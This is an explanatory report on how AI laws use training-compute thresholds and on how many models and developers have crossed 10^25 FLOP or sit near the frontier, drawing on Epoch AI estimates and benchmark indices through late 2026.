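# How many developers build frontier AI, and how fast do followers catch up?

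## Why do AI rules assume that only a few companies build frontier models?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model, like those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, with capabilities at or near the highest that any model has reached. Since 2023, the European Union, the US federal government and several American states have written rules for developers of these models. Most of the rules place extra duties, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting serious incidents, on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train.

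The thresholds are high, and the officials who set them expected few firms to meet them. In early 2025 the European Commission's Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, attributed the models in question to "a handful of companies", but noted that this might change. The expectation matters because a regulator can read five safety plans closely and, if everyone else is years behind, has time to learn from whatever goes wrong at the leading firms. The same rules would work rather differently with fifty firms, or with rivals a few months behind.

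### Training compute

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. The adjusting consists of multiplications and additions, each of which is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. The US Commerce Department's proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) followed the industry convention, which counts multiplying two numbers and adding a third as two operations.

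Outsiders can estimate the total from the size of the model and its data. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs roughly 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, which comes to 10^25. (In models that switch on only some of their parameters for each token, only those count.)

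The Commerce Department's proposal covered computing clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take a million seconds, or just under twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs fall short of peak speed, and at 30 to 50% of it, a common assumption, the same work would take three to six weeks.

Lawmakers care about what a model can do rather than how much computing power was used to train it. Nobody can test a model before it exists, but a developer has to reserve the computing power before training starts. The European Commission relies on this, saying that a provider can know before training ends that its model will cross the compute threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing.

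Compute also roughly tracks capability. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, a survey for the research group Epoch AI, searched benchmark leaderboards for large models because the models with the most training compute tend to perform best. The survey estimates that a 10^23 FLOP run costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more at late-2023 cloud prices. If cost rises in proportion to compute, a 10^25 run costs tens of millions, which matches the Commission's figure in euros, and a 10^26 run costs hundreds of millions. A FLOP threshold is therefore also a crude test of wealth, and a small firm or university lab is unlikely to cross it by accident.

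The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, criticized this stand-in early on, objecting that the compute thresholds in the Commerce Department's proposal could overlook strong models that use less compute. The objection is fair. Larger training runs do better than smaller ones when the methods are the same, but methods improve, and a later model can match an earlier one with fewer operations. A fixed FLOP threshold therefore corresponds to a higher level of capability each year.

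### Open-weight and closed models

How a developer releases a model matters as much for these rules as how it trains one. With a closed model, users send requests to the developer or a selected partner, which keeps the parameters on its own machines. The developer can watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters (also called weights), run them on their own hardware and modify them, and the developer can't recall them. The European Commission notes that users can more easily circumvent or remove the safeguards of open-weight models, though it also expects open release to bring considerable benefits, including for safety research.

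The EU exempts many open-source models from some of its paperwork, but not those in its top category. Developers of models in that category may have to deal with the risks before release, because little can be done afterwards.

When the first compute thresholds appeared, open-weight models were well below them. Rahman and colleagues found that 38 of the 81 models in their dataset were downloadable, but most of those had used between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP in training. The largest, Falcon-180B, had used 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth of their estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.

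### Whom the rules cover

| Rule | Compute line | Other tests | Provision for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, since revoked) | Above 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Also covered large computing clusters | Commerce Department to update the line |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Above 10^25 FLOP | Commission can designate other models | Commission to amend the line when necessary |
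| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | More duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | State technology department advises the legislature every year from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Above 10^26 operations | Same revenue line | State office recommends updates every year from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10^26 operations | Same revenue line | State agency recommends updates every year from 2029 |

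The American figure comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing powerful models, and the department proposed quarterly reports on any training run above 10^26 operations, including runs planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalized its rule. The figure is still used in the Illinois law, and the law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces that threshold to the order.

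The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model counts as a model "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models so far. The Act presumes that a model above the threshold has them. The Commission can also designate a model below it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, based on criteria such as test results and the number of users. Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties apply to any developer that puts such a model on the EU market, regardless of its location or revenue.

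The category in Article 51 moves with the frontier, because it covers models that are among the most capable of their time, but the threshold stays fixed until somebody changes it. The drafters saw this problem and told the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" so that it reflects the state of the art. On 27 July 2026 it was still 10^25, although the EU had amended other parts of the Act that year, and people disagree about whether to raise it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, dates the duties for general-purpose models from August 2025 and their enforcement from a year later.

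According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model) with more than 10^26 operations. Every such "frontier developer" must report critical safety incidents and publish a short report with each new model, including details such as its release date and intended uses. A "large" frontier developer, one that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year together with its affiliates, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarize its risk assessments, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

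Legislators narrowed the bill as it moved through the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold. They also removed a proposed power for the Attorney General to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, and instead required the technology department to advise the legislature each year.

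New York's rules are now nearly the same as California's. The first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act defined a large developer by its spending on computation. A 2026 amendment replaced that with California's revenue test, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the 10^26 operations, along with the original training run, and exempts accredited universities in the state for academic research. Companies that only build on other firms' models are not frontier developers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large frontier developers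 must also file a disclosure statement with a state office and share the office's running costs, so each firm's bill depends on how many of them there are.

Illinois followed in July 2026. Its law takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as New York's. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same compute and revenue thresholds, but also requires a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers. This requirement starts in 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

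Under the revenue test, a start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells little stays in the lighter tier, however capable its model is. A small lab inside a big conglomerate can fall into the heavier tier if it has crossed the 10^26 compute line, because its affiliates' revenue counts. The test spares young companies some cost, but it also means that the number of "large frontier developers" can be higher or lower than the number of developers at the frontier.

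### What officials knew about the numbers

Most official statements about coverage describe the companies covered without estimating how many there are. In TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, Andrew Gounardes, the state senator who sponsored New York's act, is quoted referring to "the largest companies". The Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) refers to "some of the nation's leading artificial intelligence companies". In a California Legislature bill analysis, SB 53's author stressed that the bill reached only companies with a model at 10^26 FLOP, which were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

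In September 2024 the Commerce Department assessed that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded its thresholds for models and computing clusters, and that all of them were well-resourced technology companies. It gave this range because federal agencies have to consider whether a new rule would burden small businesses, which the department described as firms with at most $47 million in yearly revenue (less in some industries). The exact number of companies hardly mattered for that question. The range is not much use as a count of frontier developers, since it starts at zero and the department did not show how it reached it.

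The department also observed that the 10^26 line lay above "all or virtually all models in use", citing the Epoch AI survey. If a rule covers few firms because hardly any have reached the line yet, the small number is not evidence of a lasting barrier. The department partly conceded this, since it expected the number of covered companies to grow over the next few years and hoped that updates to the line would limit the growth.

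In the spring of 2024, a survey by Rahman and colleagues also found very few models trained with 10^25 FLOP or more, though it counted 81 above 10^23. But 21 of those large models dated from 2022 and 42 from 2023, and at each level of compute, once one model had reached it, others followed at an increasing rate. The compute used to train the top models was growing about fourfold a year, fast enough to take them past 10^26 FLOP within 2024. Rahman and colleagues warned that compute thresholds might have to rise to stay focused on the leading models. A later forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, likewise predicts that more new models will pass any fixed compute threshold each year than the year before.

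The data were also incomplete. Another 86 models might have passed 10^23 FLOP, but their developers had not published enough to tell, and Anthropic's Claude 3 was among the models with unknown compute. Some labs may have trained large models without announcing them. More importantly, Rahman and colleagues counted models. They thought it would be useful to know how many organizations could build one at this scale, but their survey did not cover that. The survey also could not have guided the choice of the original thresholds, because it appeared after the executive order and was partly a response to it and to the EU's Act. It was good evidence that there were few models at the frontier in early 2024, but it did not show how long that would last.

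### Four claims in one

For the purpose of these rules, "only a few companies build frontier models" is at least four claims, and any of them can be false while the others are true.

The rules assume, first, that few models exceed the compute threshold. We can check this by counting the models above 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and tracking how fast the count grows. All the laws described here use a fixed threshold, meaning a set number of operations, so the count should rise as computing gets cheaper, even if the leading group of developers never changes. A relative threshold, set at some fraction of the largest training run to date, would rise with the frontier and keep the count steadier.

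Another claim is that few developers make these models. The number of developers can stay low while the number of models grows rapidly, because one company may release a dozen models in a year. The number of developers matters most to a regulator who has to read safety plans and answer incident reports. It depends on choices such as whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model counts as the developer of a new one.

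All of the laws also depend on an unstated claim that followers arrive late. A leader is a developer whose best model is at or very near the frontier, and a follower is one that reaches a level of capability after a leader has. The lag is the number of months between the two. It differs from the score gap, which is the difference in benchmark scores on a given day, and a small score gap can take a long time to close. If the lag is short and the follower needs less compute, both counts can stay low while a company below the compute line builds a model as capable as the ones that worried lawmakers. Measuring the lag between public releases can make followers look closer than they are, because leaders may use a model internally for months before releasing it.

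The evidence from 2024 was mixed on this point. Open-weight models such as Falcon-180B were far behind closed models in training compute. But Rahman and colleagues took the large share of downloadable models as a sign that new capabilities become widely available soon after they first appear in closed models.

The last claim is that cost keeps newcomers out. The official figures are tens of millions of euros for a training run at the EU's threshold and hundreds of millions of dollars for the companies California wants to regulate. Those are prices for a run of a certain size at a certain time. For newcomers, the cost to measure is that of matching a capability another developer has already demonstrated. It can fall much faster, since a follower can use published methods and cheaper chips. A follower can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique known as distillation,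 which New York's original RAISE Act took into account. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the act defined a frontier model as one with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs, but it also counted models distilled from a frontier model, starting at $5 million. The amended act has no such clause.

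## How many models have been trained with more than 10^25 operations?

In the best-documented public count, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. It believed another 22 were below that threshold but could not rule them out. Its published list still had the same 33 models in late November 2026, so there is no exact public figure for today. The total has grown since mid-2025 and may have doubled.

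Counting is difficult because many developers of closed models keep their training compute secret. Epoch AI has to find the models and then estimate each one's compute, with methods that range from simple multiplication to informed guesswork.

### Finding the candidates

Epoch AI's staff began by going through the recent releases of seven developers known to have enough hardware for a training run of this size: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. They then looked more briefly at other developers already in Epoch's database. Five models on the final list are from Anthropic, which isn't one of the seven, so the brief checks and the later steps clearly matter.

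The staff then searched leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on benchmarks (standard tests) or by users' votes. The benchmarks included MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. A model became a candidate if it scored at least as well as the weakest of three older models that had used at least 10^25 FLOP: the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. For Chinese developers, the staff also searched two Chinese leaderboards and picked out every model that beat models just under 10^25 FLOP, such as Yi Lightning. They also checked the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models.

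Searching by score can miss a model that was trained with 10^25 operations but turned out too badly to come near the top of a leaderboard. Searching more widely helps. For their 2024 survey, Rahman and colleagues ran web searches in 15 languages besides English and learned of many large models from Chinese-language media. Most of those were probably far below 10^25, since the survey covered anything above 10^23.

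Image and video generators needed a separate search because they have no standard benchmarks. Epoch AI compared them with models whose training compute was known. Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator, used less than 10^23 FLOP, and some of the best image generators of 2025 came from firms too small to afford 10^25, so Epoch AI listed no image models. Meta's video generator Movie Gen used slightly less than 10^25. OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 produced better video, and both companies had plenty of chips, so Epoch AI counted those two models, along with Veo 3, as above 10^25. It found no audio, biology or game-playing models at this scale.

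### Three ways to estimate training compute

Occasionally a developer publishes the total, as Inflection AI did for Inflection-2. More often it publishes the model's size and the amount of training data, and the total follows from the six-operations rule of thumb, set out as a formula in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the group's guide to its methods:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

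The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. The model first processes the token and makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The training software then works backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. If the developer trains on the same data several times, the tokens are counted each time.

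Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, is an easy case because Meta disclosed both numbers. The model has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold. There is little room for error here, and nobody needs inside information to check it.

The second method multiplies the number of chips by how long they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached in practice. Epoch AI gives the example of ImageGPT, an early OpenAI model trained for roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s. A V100 can perform up to 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second, and a day has 86,400 seconds. If the chips ran at 30% of peak speed, the total is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

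Epoch AI prefers the first method because developers seldom publish the share of peak speed they reached. Sometimes the number format is also unknown, which alone could change the estimate for MedBERT, a medical model, by a factor of four. The estimate for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, is based on hardware and training time, but OpenAI never confirmed either, so Epoch AI relied on second-hand reports.

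Training compute can also be estimated from cost instead of chip counts. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI divided the known cost of training by a cloud company's rental price for the chips. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had only comments from Anthropic suggesting that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Those comments are consistent with anything from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, and the list uses 3.4 × 10^25.

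When a developer discloses nothing useful about a model's training compute, Epoch AI estimates it from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known. It then uses each curve to find the compute that would normally produce the model's score, and takes the median across all available benchmarks. Because training methods improve over time, it fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

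Epoch AI tested this method by leaving out models whose training compute was known and estimating their compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5. In two of the seven comparisons, the method put a model above the 10^25 threshold that was in fact below it. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which had used 7.9 × 10^24, and 2.0 × 10^25 for a Llama 3 model that had used 6.3 × 10^24. It never made the opposite mistake, but only two of the seven true figures were above the threshold, and both were for the same Llama model.

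Only seven comparisons were made, all with open-weight models because their compute is known, and closed models may differ. Estimates for newer models may also be too high, because a curve fitted to older models will overstate the compute of newer ones if developers learn to get better scores from the same compute. Epoch AI declined to use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high.

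The benchmark method also fails for "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering. Part of their score comes from compute used to answer questions rather than to train the model. Epoch AI relies instead on circumstantial evidence, arguing that OpenAI probably built these models on one at least as good as GPT-4o, which was trained with more than 10^25 operations, and that it had enough chips for a run of that size. This argument is reasonable, but it only establishes plausibility and doesn't estimate the training compute.

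### How firm is the figure of 33?

Epoch AI labels each entry on the list by the quality of its estimate. Each label is shown below with its usual basis and examples.

| Label | Models | Usual basis | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-precision | 9 | Published total, published size and data, or good information about hardware and time | Llama 3.1 405B, Nemotron-4 340B, Grok-3 |
| Low-precision | 14 | Benchmark scores, reported costs, second-hand hardware details | GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
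| Speculative | 10 | Comparison with other models, the developer's resources | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sora |
| Not on the list, but not ruled out | 22 | Margin of error includes the line, or too little information | Kling, Seedance |

Estimates for 24 of the 33 models are low-precision or speculative, and eight of the speculative entries have no FLOP figure. Counting only the high-precision entries gives 9 models, adding the low-precision ones gives 23, and including every model that Epoch AI could not rule out gives 55.

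I don't think this suggests that the true number in mid-2025 might have been 9, because a poor estimate of a model's training compute can still be good evidence that the model was trained with more than 10^25 operations.

GPT-4.5, estimated at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, would fall below 10^25 only if the estimate were more than six times too high. The speculative group also includes some of the strongest models of their time, from companies that could easily afford the compute.

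The doubtful cases are the models close to the threshold of 10^25 operations. Eight of the 14 low-precision estimates are within a factor of 2.2 of it. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro are both estimated at 1.6 × 10^25, and if those are overestimates by an average-sized error, the true figures are about 7 × 10^24. Inflection-2.5 is even closer, at 1.0 × 10^25. Inflection AI said the model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which works out at 8.4 × 10^24, but Epoch AI raised the estimate because the model beat its predecessor, Inflection-2, for which the company had reported 1.0 × 10^25. Some of the 22 excluded models are probably above the threshold. The two kinds of error partly cancel out, so the total is more reliable than many of the individual estimates.

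New models also account for only part of the list's growth. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* had only "a few models" that likely exceeded 10^25 operations, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. A year later there were 33. Many of these were new, but Rahman and colleagues already knew about Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Sora in April 2024 and had no compute estimates for them. Those models were added because Epoch AI found ways to estimate or reason about their compute.

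### What counts as one model

A developer may release a dozen products from one expensive training run. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts distinct training runs, so later training on top of an existing model doesn't create a new entry. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one model, for example, because the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. (Both are below 10^25 FLOP, so they illustrate the rule without affecting the total.)

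Epoch AI's list of 33 similarly leaves out all fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download and train a little more for a particular purpose. This is partly because, when Epoch AI drew up the list, discussions about the EU AI Act suggested that regulators would not treat a fine-tuned model separately unless the changes significantly modified its risks.

The rule is hard to apply when developers don't disclose which model they built on. The list has separate entries for o1 and o3, although Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built both on an existing frontier model. If that model was GPT-4o, a strict count of training runs would treat all three as one, and the total would fall by two.

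Counting every release would instead raise the total, and by much more. Epoch AI's mid-2026 table of model scores has ten OpenAI entries from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, excluding the small "mini" and "nano" versions. OpenAI hasn't published which of them share a training run, so they could add between one and ten models, depending on that and on the counting rule.

How later training is counted can also decide whether a model reaches 10^25 operations. Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute separately from the main total, whereas New York's amended law adds fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run. The difference used to be small, but it matters more for a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight release from April 2026. Epoch AI puts that model at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so another 3% would take it to 10^25.

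### The count in late 2026

Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations still stops in mid-2025, and none of the ten short analyses in its *Data Insights* from 18 September to 3 December 2026 updates the total. Its main database, which is separate, is kept fairly current. An automated search looks for new models every week, and major ones should appear within two weeks of release. The database held more than 3,700 models on 24 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page.

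Other data from Epoch AI do allow a minimum count. Its mid-2026 table lists at least three later models above 10^25 FLOP: xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26, GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10^25. If each had its own training run, they bring the total to 36. All three figures are speculative, which in the main database means that the true value could be about 31 times higher or lower. For Qwen3-Max, that range runs from 5 × 10^23 to almost 5 × 10^26, so it is very uncertain whether the model exceeded 10^25.

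The count of 36 is almost certainly too low. The same table has no compute figure for five models from 2026: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. All five score higher than GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. The reasoning that put GPT-4.1 and o3 on the list in 2025 would put most of these models there too. That reasoning is weaker now, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost matched GPT-5 on the index with less than 10^25 FLOP. But the companies that built the missing models are among the richest in the field, and a training run of 10^25 FLOP is now small for them.

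In 2024, developers released an average of roughly two models a month trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. At that pace, the 17 months from the end of June 2025 to the end of November 2026 would add 34 models, for a total of about 67. This extrapolation could easily be off by twenty. A total of about 67 would fit the forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* of 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028.

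The trade site Tech Jacks Solutions published two other totals in the spring of 2026. In April, its *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* attributed a count of 12 "notable" models to a new report from Epoch AI. Less than two weeks later, its *Epoch AI May 2026* put the number at more than 30. The site acknowledged that it had no working link to the source and did not know whether new models or a new method explained the increase. On 7 May, its *Models Above EU AI Act Systemic Risk Threshold Have More Than Doubled* repeated the higher number secondhand. By the middle of the month, the site was again reporting 12.

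The cumulative number of models above a fixed threshold can't fall from 30 to 12. The higher figure is probably out of date, since Epoch AI used the phrase "over 30 AI models" in June 2025. The site's other numbers also suggest that it used old or second-hand data. It reported that training compute had grown 44-fold a year from 2023 to 2026, compared with 3.8-fold before. Both numbers appear in DataHub's *Epoch Data on AI Models*, a third-party copy of the database, but there the 44-fold increase applies only to the median model between 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI itself estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year.

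The figure of 12 is harder to explain, but it may come from counting only notable models that have a compute figure in the database. Such a count would be well below 33, because eight models on the 2025 list never had a figure and others have since had theirs removed. For example, GPT-4o was listed at 3.8 × 10^25 in 2025, but its compute is blank in Epoch AI's table from May 2026. The same is true of Claude Opus 4. Neither 12 nor "more than 30" is a usable count for 2026.

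### Models that outsiders cannot count

All of these totals leave out unannounced models, including abandoned runs and models that a company trains for internal use and never mentions. Epoch AI assumes that the largest models of any period will generally become public, though often some time after training ends. An announced model can be counted even if it hasn't been released. For example, the list of 33 includes Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training when Epoch AI added it with a preliminary estimate.

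The number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is unknown. Rahman and colleagues raised this problem in 2024, when a run that large was a major undertaking for any company. It is much less of one now. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026. A run at the EU's threshold would cost tens of millions of dollars, less than 1% of that. A leading developer could therefore train several models above the threshold as experiments, without any of them becoming a product.

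Models are also hard to count when a company sells a chatbot without making clear whether it trained the underlying model or uses another company's. Rahman and colleagues, for instance, could not tell whether some of Microsoft's and Salesforce's chatbots ran on the companies' own models or on OpenAI's. The total could therefore be too high or too low, depending on whether such products are counted as new models.

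Coverage will probably also get worse for models that are large but no longer exceptional. Epoch AI gives priority to notable models, such as those that set a record or attract many users. In 2025 it knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them counted as notable, and only 84 of those had a compute estimate. It warned that a count of notable models could be too low by a factor of four or more among models trained with 100 to 1,000 times less compute than the frontier. The largest known run, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is already fifty times above the EU's threshold, and the gap is widening toward that range.

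The European Commission should have better information than any outside group, because providers must notify it when a model reaches the threshold. Outside groups are least certain about the newest closed models, because developers disclose the least about them.

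## How many developers does that amount to?

Twelve developers trained the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list. By early December 2026, between 13 and 17 developers had trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Only five or six had a publicly available model within six months of the best one, and three had held first place on a major index in the past year.

### From 33 models to 12 developers

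Sorting Epoch AI's 33 models by developer gives the following:

| Developer | Country | Models | Largest estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | 8 | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Google | US | 6 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Anthropic | US | 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) |
| Meta | US | 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 |
| xAI | US | 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Mistral | France | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | China | 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
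| Inflection AI | US | 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| ByteDance | China | 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Nvidia | US | 1 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Huawei | China | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the 33.

The count of developers is more reliable than the count of models. Epoch AI could be wrong about several of OpenAI's eight models and OpenAI would still be on the list. The three developers with the most models have no high-precision estimates, but they are the least likely to come off the list. Seven of the other nine have at least one high-precision estimate. The remaining two, Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco, are doubtful because they have only low-precision estimates fairly close to the threshold. The count could also be too low, because the 22 models that Epoch AI could not rule out include the video generator Kling, whose maker,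 Kuaishou, isn't among the twelve.

Only xAI and Anthropic had models estimated to exceed the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI has since removed its estimate for Anthropic's model, Claude Opus 4. Other companies may well have crossed the threshold by now, but no public estimate shows it.

### Additions since mid-2025

Alibaba is the only newcomer with a published estimate above 10^25 FLOP, and that estimate, for Qwen3-Max, is speculative. Several others are close. In Epoch AI's mid-2026 table, open-weight models that five different developers released between July 2025 and January 2026 fall between 4.2 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Two of those developers had not yet crossed 10^25: DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Chinese start-up behind the Kimi models. Doubling the training compute of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 would take it over that threshold, and DeepSeek has since come within 3% of it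 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Moonshot has probably crossed the threshold of 10^25 training operations. Its Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz (2026), but only the parameters active for each token count toward training compute. Amazon's recent Ergo model gives some idea of the active share. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, lists it at 1.1 trillion parameters with 55 billion active, or 5%. If Kimi K3 has the same share, Moonshot would have reached 10^25 operations with about 12 trillion tokens, fewer than Meta used for Llama 3.1 in 2024.

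Ergo itself would need about 30 trillion tokens. That is a large but plausible amount, since Epoch AI's compute figure for one of Alibaba's 2025 models implies about 36 trillion. With that much data, Ergo's training compute would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The American start-up Thinking Machines is harder to classify. Its first large model, Inkling, has 975 billion parameters, so at the same 5% it would need about 34 trillion tokens.

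Based on rough guesses from parameter counts, the total would be 13 developers if only Alibaba joins the original twelve, 15 if Moonshot and Amazon also join, and 17 if DeepSeek and Thinking Machines do too.

### Three counts for December 2026

A company can have trained a large model without being at the frontier. Two stricter tests, applied at the same date, give much smaller counts. Both cover only publicly available models.

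| Definition | Count | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Ever above 10^25 FLOP | 13 to 17 | The original twelve and Alibaba; probably Moonshot and Amazon; possibly DeepSeek and Thinking Machines |
| Best model within six months of the frontier | 5 or 6 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Moonshot, Amazon; probably Meta |
| First place on a major index in the past year | 3 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic |

For the six-month test, Raschka used an index that puts models from different years on one scale and looked up when a closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Both are within six months, but Ergo's score matches that of Claude Fable 5, which dates from June 9, so Amazon will stop qualifying on December 9 unless it releases a better model.

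Meta may count as a sixth developer. In October its Muse Wonder model had the best result on one of the nine tests in the main index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models. Its overall score was no higher than 50, though, against 58 for the leader. DeepSeek and Z.ai seem further behind. Their best models with released weights scored 32 on the same index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, released Grok 4.5 in July, but it scored below Claude Opus 4.8, a model from before June, so it is now outside the window.

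First place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index has changed hands repeatedly, but only among three companies. According to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led in January 2026 with 50 points, one ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and two ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reported that Google moved into first place when it launched Gemini 3.1 Pro in February. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led from its release until at least mid-July, and Claude Fable 5.2 led in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

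The same three developers lead the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 in February, about a point above the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models, although the margins of error are several points wide. OpenAI had the top score in the spring. By late October, OpenAI and Anthropic were tied at 169, with Google at 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Fable 5.2 then reached 174.

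Counting developers by score gap is less stable than counting by time, because the count depends on which tests the index includes. On October 23, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Artificial Analysis had scored the new model at 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. The best OpenAI and Google scores that Willison listed were both 53, so at least four developers were within five points of the top. Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of the index, in which Opus 5.5 still scored 58, but Google's best model scored 50 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. Only Anthropic and OpenAI were still within five points.

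The models had not changed in those four days. The new version has more science tasks, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro did badly, and 60% of it is tests with private questions or answers, which developers can't easily train for. Both changes could explain the drop, and the published scores don't separate their effects. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best result of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test in both versions. If leading a single test were enough, five developers would have qualified in October: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Moonshot.

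### Entry and exit

A count of every developer that has ever passed 10^25 FLOP doesn't fall when a company leaves the frontier. Inflection AI is the clearest example. It trained Inflection-2 in 2023 and followed it with Inflection-2.5 in March 2024. Later that month, Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff, and the remaining company turned to selling services to businesses. Inflection still accounts for two of the 33 models and one of the twelve developers.

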